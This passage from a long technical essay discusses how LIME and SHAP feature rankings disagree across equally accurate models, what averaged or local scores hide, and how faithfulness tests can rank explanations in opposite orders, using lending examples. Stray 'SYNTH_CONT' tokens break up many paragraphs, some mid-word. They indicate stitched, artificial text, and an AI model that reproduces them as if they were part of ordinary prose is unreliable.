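| Breast cancer | Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Synthetic credit | Income, debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Synthetic credit | Credit score, years employed | 0.92 | 12% |
| Synthetic credit | Income, credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

High correlation makes the order of two features random only if they also matter about equally to the model's predictions. Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs in a set of 32,581 real loans, and none had an unstable order. The size and column names suggest that this is the dataset Pratama and Tseng used, where LIME and SHAP ranked different features first. A ranking can therefore stay the same when the model is retrained and still depend heavily on the method.

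When several features are close substitutes, the reasons given to individual applicants can vary widely from model to model. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on simulated lending data in which five features were different kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% got a different top reason depending on the model.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets. In 68% of them, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than a tenth of retrainings. A dataset counted if it had one such pair anywhere in the ranking, so the figure doesn't show how often the leading reasons would change.

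### Averaging models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend replacing the full ranking with one that allows ties. A lender would train perhaps 25 models with different seeds, average their SHAP scores and test whether the scores for each pair of features differ reliably. The test divides the average gap between the two scores by its standard error, and the lender reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. Suppose income scores 0.01 higher than debt-to-income ratio on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the 25 models. The standard error is 0.05/√25 = 0.01, so the result is 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the lender gives the two as joint reasons in its letter.

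On German credit data, the order of two features, type of job and having a telephone, flipped 40% of the time with single models but never with averages of 25 models. Other pairs need many more models. In the breast-cancer data, the order of perimeter and area still flipped about 30% of the time with averages of 25, and the number of models needed is roughly 120 by Caraker and colleagues' formula.

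A pair of features that passes the test has a clear order on average, but the model that made the decision may still rank them the other way round. With 25 models, a result of exactly 1.96 means the average gap is only 0.39 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 35% of the models reverse the average order.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes ranking one feature above another only if all sufficiently accurate models agree. This might rank late payments above both income and debt without ranking income against debt. A lender could also remove the ambiguity between two interchangeable features by dropping one before training, but that would change the model and perhaps some of its decisions.

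### What carries over to LIME

The theorem doesn't depend on how the attributions are computed, so it applies to LIME whenever two models reverse a pair of LIME scores. The models 3*A* + 1.5*B* and 1.5*A* + 3*B* reverse the scores of *A* and *B*, which LIME can detect because it samples the two features independently.

The measured rates of disagreement apply less well to LIME, because they come mainly from SHAP. Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.66 between tree models and 0.58 between tree models and logistic regression. This gap of 0.08 is much smaller than the 0.26 found with SHAP, although the SHAP figure covers all 24 datasets.

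*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found less variation with LIME than with SHAP. On wine-quality data, 27 models from two families almost always had the same top feature under LIME. Under SHAP, the top feature differed between models in 10–12% of cases on both of the study's datasets. The study does not treat the agreement under LIME as evidence that LIME's explanations are valid.

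LIME's rankings agree across models perhaps partly because it samples broadly, which can hide differences in how the models treat one applicant. If two models rely on different features for her, a method that gives both the same ranking must be wrong about at least one.

LIME's explanations can still differ considerably between models of similar accuracy. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four such classifiers to identify people who had had a heart attack, then ran LIME on one person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Body mass index counted towards it in one and against it in three. Because the example covers only one person, and small scores can change sign between runs of LIME, it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they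 are.

### Does an explanation have to fit models the lender didn't use?

A lender could reply that only one model rejected the applicant, so the explanation needs to be faithful only to that model. Caraker and colleagues partly agree, noting that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking and that the conflict arises only when someone retrains the model, audits it or compares it with another.

The reply is persuasive for an applicant who asks why she was turned down. Suppose the lender's model relies almost entirely on income, while other equally accurate models rely on debt-to-income ratio. Averaging feature importance over all of them would make both look like reasons for her rejection. The average would fairly summarize what good models do, but it would misdescribe the lender's decision, and she might try to improve a ratio that the lender's model barely uses.

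The reply is weaker if she wants to know what to do before applying again. By then the lender may have retrained the model, and the new one may rely on the other feature. The ranking also isn't evidence that income is a better reason than debt-to-income ratio in general, since an equally accurate model would have given the opposite ranking. For these purposes, the lender would need to tell her that the two features are nearly interchangeable, even if its current model relies more on one of them.

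Even an explanation that is faithful to the right model can leave out something important. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, a past default was among the strongest predictors in a logistic regression but came sixteenth of 17 in the ensemble's SHAP ranking. They attribute this to loan grade, a rating that, by their account, already reflects past defaults and the interest rate, so the default record adds little once the ensemble uses the grade. A letter based on the ensemble's ranking would give the grade as a reason and omit the default that helped determine it.

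## What can local rankings show about the model as a whole?

An auditor who asks whether a lender's model uses sex, or which features it relies on most, is asking about all applicants, but LIME and KernelSHAP explain one applicant's result at a time. To learn about the whole model, people read several explanations, have a program choose a varied set to read, or average the scores over a whole dataset. All three methods can expose a feature that the model shouldn't be using. They give much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, because a small selection can miss a rule that affects few people, and an average can hardly change because of it.

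### Reading a varied selection of cases

In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a feature can matter to the model overall but not near a particular case, and vice versa. Even so, a few explanations can reveal a recurring fault. "Posting", one of the irrelevant words LIME listed for their text classifier, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were about atheism. A random sample of ten posts would include the word at least once about 92% of the time. In the test with wolves and huskies, 12 of 27 students suggested snow as a possible feature before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

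Nobody has time to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME (short for submodular pick) to choose a small, varied set. It works as follows:

1. Explain every case in a dataset and put the absolute scores in a table *W*, with a row for each case and a column for each feature.
2. Give each feature *j* an importance score that grows with its scores across all *n* cases:

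$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

3. Define the coverage of a set of cases *V* as the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\bigr]\; I_j$$

4. Pick the case with the highest coverage, then repeatedly add the case that raises coverage most, until the set is as large as the reader has time for.

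A second case with the same features as the first adds no coverage, so the program picks a case with different features. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME by asking people recruited online, 100 for each combination of methods, to choose between the faulty text classifier and a version trained without many of the irrelevant words. The cleaned version scored 88.6% on held-out posts, which was worse than the faulty one, and 69.0% on the separately collected web pages, which was better. Most people picked the better classifier after seeing six explanations of six words each, and more did so when SP-LIME had chosen the cases than when the cases were random. In a second experiment, people deleted words they thought the classifier shouldn't use. They deleted about 200 words with SP-LIME's cases and 157 with random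 ones, and the resulting classifiers did better on the web pages.

These faults were easy to find because they appeared throughout the dataset and "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. A lender's model may have a fault that is harder to find because it affects only one applicant in a hundred and involves a feature that looks sensible.

### What an average hides

The most common way to get a global ranking is to average each feature's absolute scores over many people. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mainly in business research, that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. In 97.8% of them, the researchers used the scores to judge how strongly features matter.

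Averaging local scores can mislead even when every score is right. Suppose a lender's model starts everyone at a 10% risk. For employees, it adds 20 percentage points for a late payment and ignores savings. For self-employed people, it adds 30 points for low savings and ignores late payments. The lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. Of 1,000 applicants, 950 are employees and 50 are self-employed. The table scores each feature by how many points the prediction would move if only that feature changed.

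| Feature | Each employee | Each self-employed person | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Low savings | 0 | 30 | 1.5 |

On average, savings seem less than a tenth as important as late payments. Yet savings alone decide whether a self-employed applicant gets a loan.

With these exact scores, SP-LIME would find the second rule. The importance of late payments is √(950 × 20), or about 138, and that of savings is √(50 × 30), or about 39. The program picks an employee first, then a self-employed person, because a second employee would add no new feature. Two applicants chosen at random would include a self-employed person only about 10% of the time.

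However, LIME's default scores are not exact in this sense. If half of all applicants have a late payment and half have low savings, LIME gives a self-employed applicant with both, whose risk is 40%, about 19 points for late payments, 6 for being self-employed and 2 for savings. About 95% of the applicants LIME invents are employees, so her scores mostly describe the rule for employees. LIME also ranks late payments first for everyone else. SP-LIME then gains nothing by picking a self-employed person, because the first explanation it picks already includes all three features. KernelSHAP does better, with 7.9 points for savings, 7.1 for self-employment and 4.8 for late payments, but it still counts late payments against her although they had no effect on her risk.

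An interaction between features can bring a feature's score close to zero in everyone's explanation. Suppose a model with 20 features adds 20 points to the risk when an applicant's home and bank account are in different countries. The data include only two countries, equally common for each feature. Changing either feature alone would move anyone's risk by 20 points. But LIME draws the two features independently, so half of the applicants it invents have a mismatch, whichever country their home is in. At the default kernel width, each feature therefore scores less than half a point for every applicant, and averaging or selecting explanations can't recover the rest of the effect.

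*Regional Explanations* tested this kind of failure on artificial models with known rules. In the simplest model, one feature decided whether the output was the sum of two other features or the sum of a different two, and each rule applied to half of the inputs. With the deciding feature excluded, LIME's top two included the features in use 53% of the time, and SHAP's did so 41% of the time. A global method that gives everyone the same ranking scored 50%, so the local methods gave almost no information specific to each input.

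The study's alternative measures how much worse each person's prediction becomes without a given feature, then groups people for whom the same features matter and averages within each group. It found the right features 97% of the time on the simplest model. On the hardest, it found them 67% of the time, compared with 44% for both LIME and SHAP. Its score rose to 94% when the researchers supplied the correct groups, so most of its errors on that model came from the grouping. The method can't separate two groups if a feature raises the output for one and lowers it equally for the other, unless it also records the direction of the effect.

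*GLEAMS* (2024) also divides the inputs into regions, fits a linear model in each, and combines the local importances into a global ranking. A reader might find the rule for self-employed people by looking at the separate regions, but the combined ranking can hide it again.

### What a low score for sex leaves open

If a model ignores sex, LIME's default score for sex is zero apart from sampling noise. But a score near zero for one applicant doesn't show that the model ignores sex. The model may use sex only for other people, just as the lender above uses savings only for the self-employed. Sex may also have opposite effects that cancel out in the score, for example if being a woman raises the predicted risk for younger applicants and lowers it for older ones.

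A Shapley value near zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, because the value is an average in which positive and negative effects can cancel out. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

Even if sex scored zero for every applicant, that would not show that the model treats men and women alike, because other features can stand in for sex. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the protected attribute is the square of another feature and the model uses only that feature. Suppose the feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the lender approves anyone with a 1. The protected attribute is then 0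 for people with a 0 and 1 for everyone else. The protected attribute's Shapley value is always zero, but the lender approves half of the people whose protected attribute is 1 and none of those whose protected attribute is 0.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that equal approval rates can be misleading too. A model might favour women through one feature and disadvantage them through another, so the two effects cancel in the totals. Ferrara's test looks for this by using local explanations for many people. It trains a second model to predict each person's group from the Shapley values of all the features. If the second model does better than chance, the features contribute differently to the first model's predictions for the two groups.

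This approach makes better use of local scores than reading only the score for sex, because it can detect other features that stand in for sex. But it would also flag a model that uses only income if men and women in the data have different incomes, so someone still has to judge whether the difference in treatment is justified.

### What a score can't say about a large change

A local score can also mislead an applicant about her own case if she plans to change a feature a lot. Suppose a model uses only savings and predicts a risk of 40% for people in the lowest quarter, 30% for the two middle quarters and 10% for the highest. An applicant is in the second-lowest quarter. LIME's score for her savings is 30 minus the average for the other three quarters (40, 30 and 10), or about +3 points. Moving up one quarter wouldn't change her risk, moving up two would cut it by 20 points, and moving down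 one would add 10. If LIME doesn't group savings into quarters, it gives a slope instead, which can't represent these steps either.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable for a large family of attribution methods, those with two properties. The first is the sum property, which they call completeness. It requires attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data. The second, linearity, requires that when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

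The user wants to know how the model's output changes as one feature *j* varies within a distance δ of the applicant's value *x<sub>j</sub>*. In particular, she wants to tell two possible behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying flat. She sees only the attributions. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Room outside the neighbourhood.** The feature can take a continuous range of values around *x<sub>j</sub>*, and some of the baseline lies further than δ from *x<sub>j</sub>*.
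- **A rich enough class of models.** For either behaviour, the possible models include ones that follow it inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Call one behaviour the null hypothesis. Specificity is the chance that the user accepts it when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when the other behaviour is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the possible models. Under these assumptions, every rule for deciding from the attributions satisfies

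$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gives 50% for both and so reaches this limit without looking at the attributions.

The proof relies on changing the model far from the applicant. Suppose two models use only debt, and past applicants' debts are spread evenly from 0 to 40,000. The applicant owes 15,000, and both models put her risk at 20%. Between 12,000 and 18,000, risk rises by one point for each extra 1,000 of debt in the first model and falls by one point in the second. Outside that range, we can shape each model so that its average risk over all past applicants is 15%. By the sum property, her debt then has an attribution of +5 points in both models. If she pays off 2,000, her risk falls by two points under the first model and rises by two under the second.

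The same construction works in reverse. Two models can behave identically near the applicant and give her debt completely different attributions.

The theorem shows that SHAP attributions alone can't guarantee anything better than chance when the model could be any member of a rich class. This doesn't mean that every SHAP ranking is wrong, or that SHAP is no better than chance on the models people actually train. Someone who knows that the model is linear can learn a lot from the attributions. But the sign of an attribution can mislead even when the model is simple. For a family of one-feature curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time.

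The theorem applies to KernelSHAP if we ignore sampling error, because the values KernelSHAP estimates have both properties. It doesn't apply directly to LIME, because default tabular LIME lacks the sum property, though it meets the linearity requirement with enough samples.

The same construction still works against LIME. Suppose the applicant's bin for debt runs from 10,000 to 20,000. We can shape the two models above so that their average outputs also equal each other, both inside the bin and outside it. LIME compares only those averages, so it gives the two models identical scores, even though one model's output rises with debt near the applicant and the other's falls.

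### Would more explanations help?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that an auditor can't learn enough about the model as a whole from explanations, even for many applicants, without also knowing something about the model's complexity. They start with all the models in a class that give an applicant the prediction she received, then keep only those that also give her the same explanation. They count the explanation as informative if this second group can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the first for a random sample of other people.

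By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Slopes at a single point are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if there are limits on how steep and curved it is. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as a variant of slope explanations. That description fits a version of LIME that samples very close to the case better than it fits the default tabular version.

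Given these results, a lender can make the same explanations more informative to an auditor by publishing a limit on the depth of its trees or on how fast its model's output can change. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) says that local methods help people understand particular predictions but can't validate a whole black-box model.

### How the methods did on trained models

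The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 cases per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded what the network did. Then they checked whether the attributions could answer two questions:

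- Does raising the feature give a higher output than lowering it?
- Does changing the feature move the output unusually far, meaning further than in 80% of comparison cases?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which have both properties, performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. On tabular data, LIME and two methods based on slopes sometimes did much better than chance, but in many cases they didn't. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a slope to be a good guide.

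The LIME results don't apply to the default software, because Bilodeau and colleagues used a version without bins that took 100 samples very close to each case. Its scores are therefore similar to slopes and suit small changes better than the default scores do.

SHAP values were never meant to answer these questions, so nobody should use them to decide which way to change a feature.

### Asking the model directly

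Someone who can query the model doesn't need to infer the answer from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly, then running the model on enough altered cases to answer it. To find out whether an applicant's risk depends on a feature, the simplest version tries *n* random values of that feature within a distance δ of hers and reports a dependence if the output changes. It never reports one that isn't there. If the largest change within that distance is at least ε, its chance of finding a dependence is at least

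$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. With a change of 1% in the output, a 5% change in the feature and a rate of 1, five queries already give a 92% chance. The cost climbs steeply when several features vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance.

A decision tree's output jumps suddenly, so there is no such rate and the formula gives no guarantee. If a feature has few possible values, a lender can try them all. For example, if late payments run from 0 to 12, thirteen queries show exactly how the model would treat this applicant at each number of late payments, with everything else fixed.

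The same approach answers questions about the whole model. In the example with the self-employed, an auditor could take all 1,000 applications, change only the savings in each and run them again. The auditor would see the risk move by 30 points for 50 people, all of them self-employed, and not at all for the rest. The average change is still only 1.5 points, so to find rules like this, the auditor has to report how many decisions change and for whom.

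Testing for direct use of sex works the same way, by changing the recorded sex on every application and counting the decisions that flip. The test would not detect the use of stand-ins for sex, because it leaves them unchanged. It can also miss a rule that applies to few people, since a random sample of 1,000 applicants has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population. And changing one feature alone can create impossible applicants, as LIME's sampler does.

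### Reading explanations as facts about the world

A ranking can describe a model correctly without showing why people default. Wang and colleagues found that 42.5% of the papers in their review treated explanations of a model as evidence about the underlying data, for example by concluding that a feature makes customers more likely to leave. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

To test this inference, they simulated 81 datasets from known formulas and trained several kinds of model on each. They applied SHAP and LIME to the most accurate one. Then they checked whether the explanations gave the right direction for each feature's effect on the true outcome, and whether ranking the features by average absolute score put them in the right order.

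On average, both methods did well, and SHAP got the direction right more often than LIME. But results were very poor on some datasets. At worst, LIME's directions were right only about half the time, no better than chance, and the correlation between SHAP's estimated rankings and the true ones fell to about 0.5. A researcher with real data has no true formula to compare with, so she can't tell directly whether her dataset is one of the bad cases.

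The test is lenient in one respect, because Wang and colleagues got the correct ranking by running the same explanation method on the true formula. If LIME overrates a feature in both the formula and the trained model, the comparison counts that as agreement. The errors they measured therefore come mostly from differences between the model and the formula, and LIME's own biases would add to them.

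Greater model accuracy improved the explanations but did not make them reliable. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Correlation between features contributed more to wrong explanations than any other property of the data. Averaging LIME's scores over repeated runs improved the results slightly but did not eliminate the very poor ones.

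Disagreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a useful warning that their feature rankings might be wrong. The more closely the models' rankings agreed with each other, the more closely they tended to match the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost no help in judging whether the rankings were right. Agreement between explanations was also a poor guide to the direction of a feature's effect, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

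Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world but can't confirm them. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find promising features, then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions. A lender would need similar causal evidence before telling applicants that low savings lead people to default, even if savings really is the top-ranked feature in its model.

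## Can a test tell which ranking is faithful?

If LIME ranks debt first for an applicant and SHAP ranks income first, a lender might run a test to see which ranking is faithful. Some tests compare a ranking with a known right answer, so they need a transparent model or artificial data. Others work on any model by changing some of the applicant's features and measuring how far the output moves. Both kinds can expose a bad ranking, but each relies on a definition of the right answer, and two reasonable definitions can favour opposite rankings.

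### Transparent models

The original test of LIME compared the words it listed with the words that transparent classifiers had used. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and limited each model to ten words per review, the same number that LIME listed. LIME recovered over 90% of the words that both types of model used. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

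That test doesn't require a definition of importance, because a word counts if the model used it at all. But a lender that shows an applicant only three of twenty features needs the ranking to be right, because the ranking determines which three she sees.

Checking a ranking requires a measure of how much each feature matters, and even a linear model allows several. The model in the earlier example was 3*A* + 1.5*B*, and the applicant had *A* = 2.1 and *B* = 3.7. Both features average 2.

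| Definition of the right answer | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Weight × value | 6.3 | 5.55 | A |
| Weight × (value − average) | 0.3 | 2.55 | B |

The weight measures how far the output moves when a feature rises by one unit. Weight times value measures how much of the total comes from each feature. The last definition shows what sets this applicant apart from the average one. LIME's default version ranks *B* first, which is right by the last definition and wrong by the other two.

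*OpenXAI* (2022), a collection of tests for explanation methods, uses the weights of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, object that the weights are the same for every applicant, so they can't be the standard for explaining one person's result. Using the weights also favours methods that score features by the model's slopes. These methods match the standard automatically because a logistic regression's slopes are proportional to its weights.

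Rahnama and colleagues use weight times value instead. That product depends on where a feature's zero lies. They rescaled numeric features so that the average became zero, which turns their definition into the last one in the table. *B* would then come first, although rescaling doesn't change the model's output for anyone.

They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 5,000 samples on 20 regression and 20 classification datasets. The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct ranking.

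| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that both methods pass for linear regression and often fail for the two classifiers. But the type of model can't explain the drop for logistic regression, because the methods were applied to its log odds, the weighted sum it computes before converting the result to a probability. That sum has the same form as a linear regression.

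The data are a more likely cause. On the six classification datasets with only numeric features, the average correlation for logistic regression was 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for KernelSHAP. On the 14 that also had categorical features, such as type of employment, it was 0.01 for both. Some of this drop probably comes from how the right answer was defined. Each category had its own yes-or-no column, and the right answer for a column was its weight times its value, which is zero for every category the applicant isn't in. KernelSHAP gives such a column a nonzero score if other people are in the category. For example, if owning a home lowers the predicted risk, KernelSHAP treats not owning one as raising the applicant's risk, while the right answer for that column is zero.

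Which method does best also depends on the measure of similarity. For logistic regression, LIME did best on rank correlation and KernelSHAP on Euclidean similarity. A third method, which replaces one feature at a time with other people's values, did best on cosine similarity.

### Artificial data

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (2023) distinguishes tests on transparent models from tests that use people's judgements or artificial data as the right answer. People may pick out features that the model ignores, and a model trained on artificial data may not learn the formula that generated the data. But artificial data let researchers control how strongly features are correlated and test models too complex to read.

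Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets with known distributions. Because the distributions are known, a tester can compute exact Shapley values for a trained model and use them as the right answer. The tester still has to decide how to fill in a hidden feature:

- **Use values that fit the other features.** If income and rent move together, rent can then get credit even when the model ignores it. Liu and colleagues call this being true to the data.
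- **Draw values without regard to the other features.** A feature that the model ignores then gets nothing. They call this being true to the model, and recommend it for explaining why a model denied a loan.

When Liu and colleagues raised the correlation between features to 0.99, LIME's score on one test fell by as much as 90%. That test compares attributions with how far the model's output moves when a feature's value is replaced with one inferred from the other features. At a correlation of 0.99, the replacement is almost the same as the original value, so part of the drop in LIME's score may come from how the test replaces features.

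They also applied five tests to explanations of the same neural network, and the best method changed from test to test. One method, breakDown, did best on a test of whether higher-ranked features move the output more when revealed in order, but it did worst on agreement with the exact Shapley values, scoring below random numbers. LIME had a correlation of 0.71 with the Shapley values but scored slightly below random numbers on the ordering test.

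*OpenXAI* cites the objection that models trained on XAI-Bench's data may not follow the intended answer, and offers a different data generator. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained neural networks on three new artificial tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. Katakam's own attribution method, also called AGOP-IxG, filters the model's slopes to remove directions in which the model's output rarely varies, then multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from its average. The right answer was the slope of the formula behind the correct class, multiplied by the same distance. The table gives average rank correlations.

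| Task | LIME | SHAP | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Few features, nonlinear | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Interactions | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

LIME's correlation of 0.70 on the linear task understates how well it did. Fifteen of the 20 features had no effect, so they tie at zero in the correct ranking. A method that ordered the other five perfectly but gave those fifteen tiny, unequal scores would reach a correlation of only about 0.76. LIME's top five contained 92% of the features that had an effect.

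On the interaction task, LIME's top six contained 37% of the correct features, compared with 30% for a random choice. The formulas in that task multiply pairs of features, and a product's positive and negative effects largely cancel in LIME's scores, as in the earlier example of homes and bank accounts in different countries.

Katakam's ground truth has its own weakness, because it uses only the formula for the correct class. A network chooses a class by comparing all three, so a feature outside that formula can still affect the choice by making another class less likely. The ground truth gives that feature zero importance, so a method that correctly credits it gets a lower score.

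Katakam also left out every case the network misclassified, since the formula might not describe how the network reached a wrong result. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but in lending the excluded cases would include people the model wrongly rejected.

### Changing features and watching the output

No one knows the correct feature ranking for a real lending model, so a tester can instead alter an applicant's features and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight such tests, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the output that supports the decision, such as the predicted risk of someone the lender rejected.

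**Infidelity** measures how badly the attributions φ predict changes in the output:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *I* is an alteration, the amount the tester subtracts from each feature. The attributions predict that the model's output will change by φ<sup>⊤</sup>*I*, the sum of each attribution times its feature's alteration. The test subtracts the actual change from this prediction, squares the difference and averages the squares over many alterations, so a lower score is better.

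**Sufficiency** measures how much of the output disappears when the tester keeps only the listed features *R* and replaces the rest with baseline values:

$$\text{SUFF}(R)=f(x)-f(x^{R})$$

Lower is better, because a low value means that the listed features are enough to produce nearly the same output.

**Comprehensiveness** measures how much disappears when the tester replaces the listed features and keeps the rest:

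$$\text{COMP}(R)=f(x)-f(x^{\setminus R})$$

Higher is better, because a high value means that the output depended on the listed features.

Suppose a model starts everyone at a 10% risk. It adds 20 points for late payments or high debt, but only once if an applicant has both. It adds another 8 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems has a risk of 38%, and the baseline is someone with none of them. The lender is choosing between two lists of two reasons:

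| List | Risk with only these problems | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Risk without these problems | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high debt | 30% | 8 | 18% | 20 |
| Late payments, short history | 38% | 0 | 30% | 8 |

The second list scores better on sufficiency, because late payments and a short history produce her full risk even without debt. The first scores better on comprehensiveness, because her risk stays at 30% unless both late payments and debt are removed. Both results describe the model correctly.

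Infidelity can favour a third explanation. If the tester removes one problem at a time, the risk falls by 0 points for late payments, 0 for debt and 8 for short history. Attributions of 0, 0 and 8 therefore have an infidelity of zero, while SHAP's attributions of 10, 10 and 8 have one of about 67. If the tester removes all three at once, the risk falls by 28 points, so SHAP's attributions have an infidelity of zero and the third explanation has one of 400.

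Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features, none of which ever lowers the output. Of the three explanations they compare, the one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two tests.

### The choices behind each test

Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The table shows these choices for six of their eight tests.

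| Test | Altered cases | Result in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any alterations the tester chooses | The attributions predict the change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features at baseline | Groups with larger total attributions move the output more | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Listed features at baseline | The output falls | One comparison |
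| Sufficiency | All other features at baseline | The output stays high | One comparison |
| OpenXAI's test of important features | Random noise in the top-ranked features | The output moves in either direction | Average |
| OpenXAI's test of unimportant features | Random noise in all other features | The output stays the same | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they measure different things, since a ranking can be read as more than one claim about the model. A ranking that puts late payments and debt first could mean that these two problems were enough to produce the applicant's risk, or that her risk depended on them. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness the second. The lender has to decide which claim it is making based on the purpose of the explanation, because a more accurate test can't settle that. Shanklin and colleagues work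 through such a decision for the notices US lenders send to rejected applicants.

This argument explains why tests disagree, but a baseline can still be unsuitable for any purpose, for example if it produces applicants who couldn't exist, as LIME's sampler does. Rahnama and colleagues note that a feature already at its average scores zero in any test that uses the average as the baseline, however heavily the model weights it. In their experiments, the explanations closest to the known answer did not always do best in tests that replaced features.

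### Tests that barely separate the methods

One way to avoid strange inputs is to remove the top-ranked features from all the data, retrain the model and see how much accuracy it loses. Katakam did this on census and credit-default data, scoring each method by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed. A lower score is better because it means the model lost more accuracy. The five methods scored between 0.394 and 0.401 on the census data and between 0.374 and 0.383 on the credit data. LIME scored best on the credit data, although it had come last on two of the three artificial tasks.

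These results don't conflict, because the retraining test uses one ranking averaged over everyone and a new model that never made the original decision. If two features are close substitutes, the new model can also rely on the one that remains, which hides the importance of the one removed.

A test that doesn't retrain the model can also fail to separate methods. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removed between 3 and 82 of the top-ranked features from the inputs to an XGBoost model. The score stayed between 0.620 and 0.622, whether the ranking came from SHAP or LIME. A lender with such a model couldn't use this test to choose between SHAP and LIME.

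### A benchmark on 32 datasets

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate models get better explanations. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 datasets, then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution.

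For each dataset, the researchers explained up to five cases per class that all three models got right, and up to five that all three got wrong. Their main measure of faithfulness, which runs from −1 to 1, is how well the attributions match the changes in output when the researchers replace features. The table gives averages for the cases that all three models got right. It groups the models by F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

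| Model's F1 score | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 70–75% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
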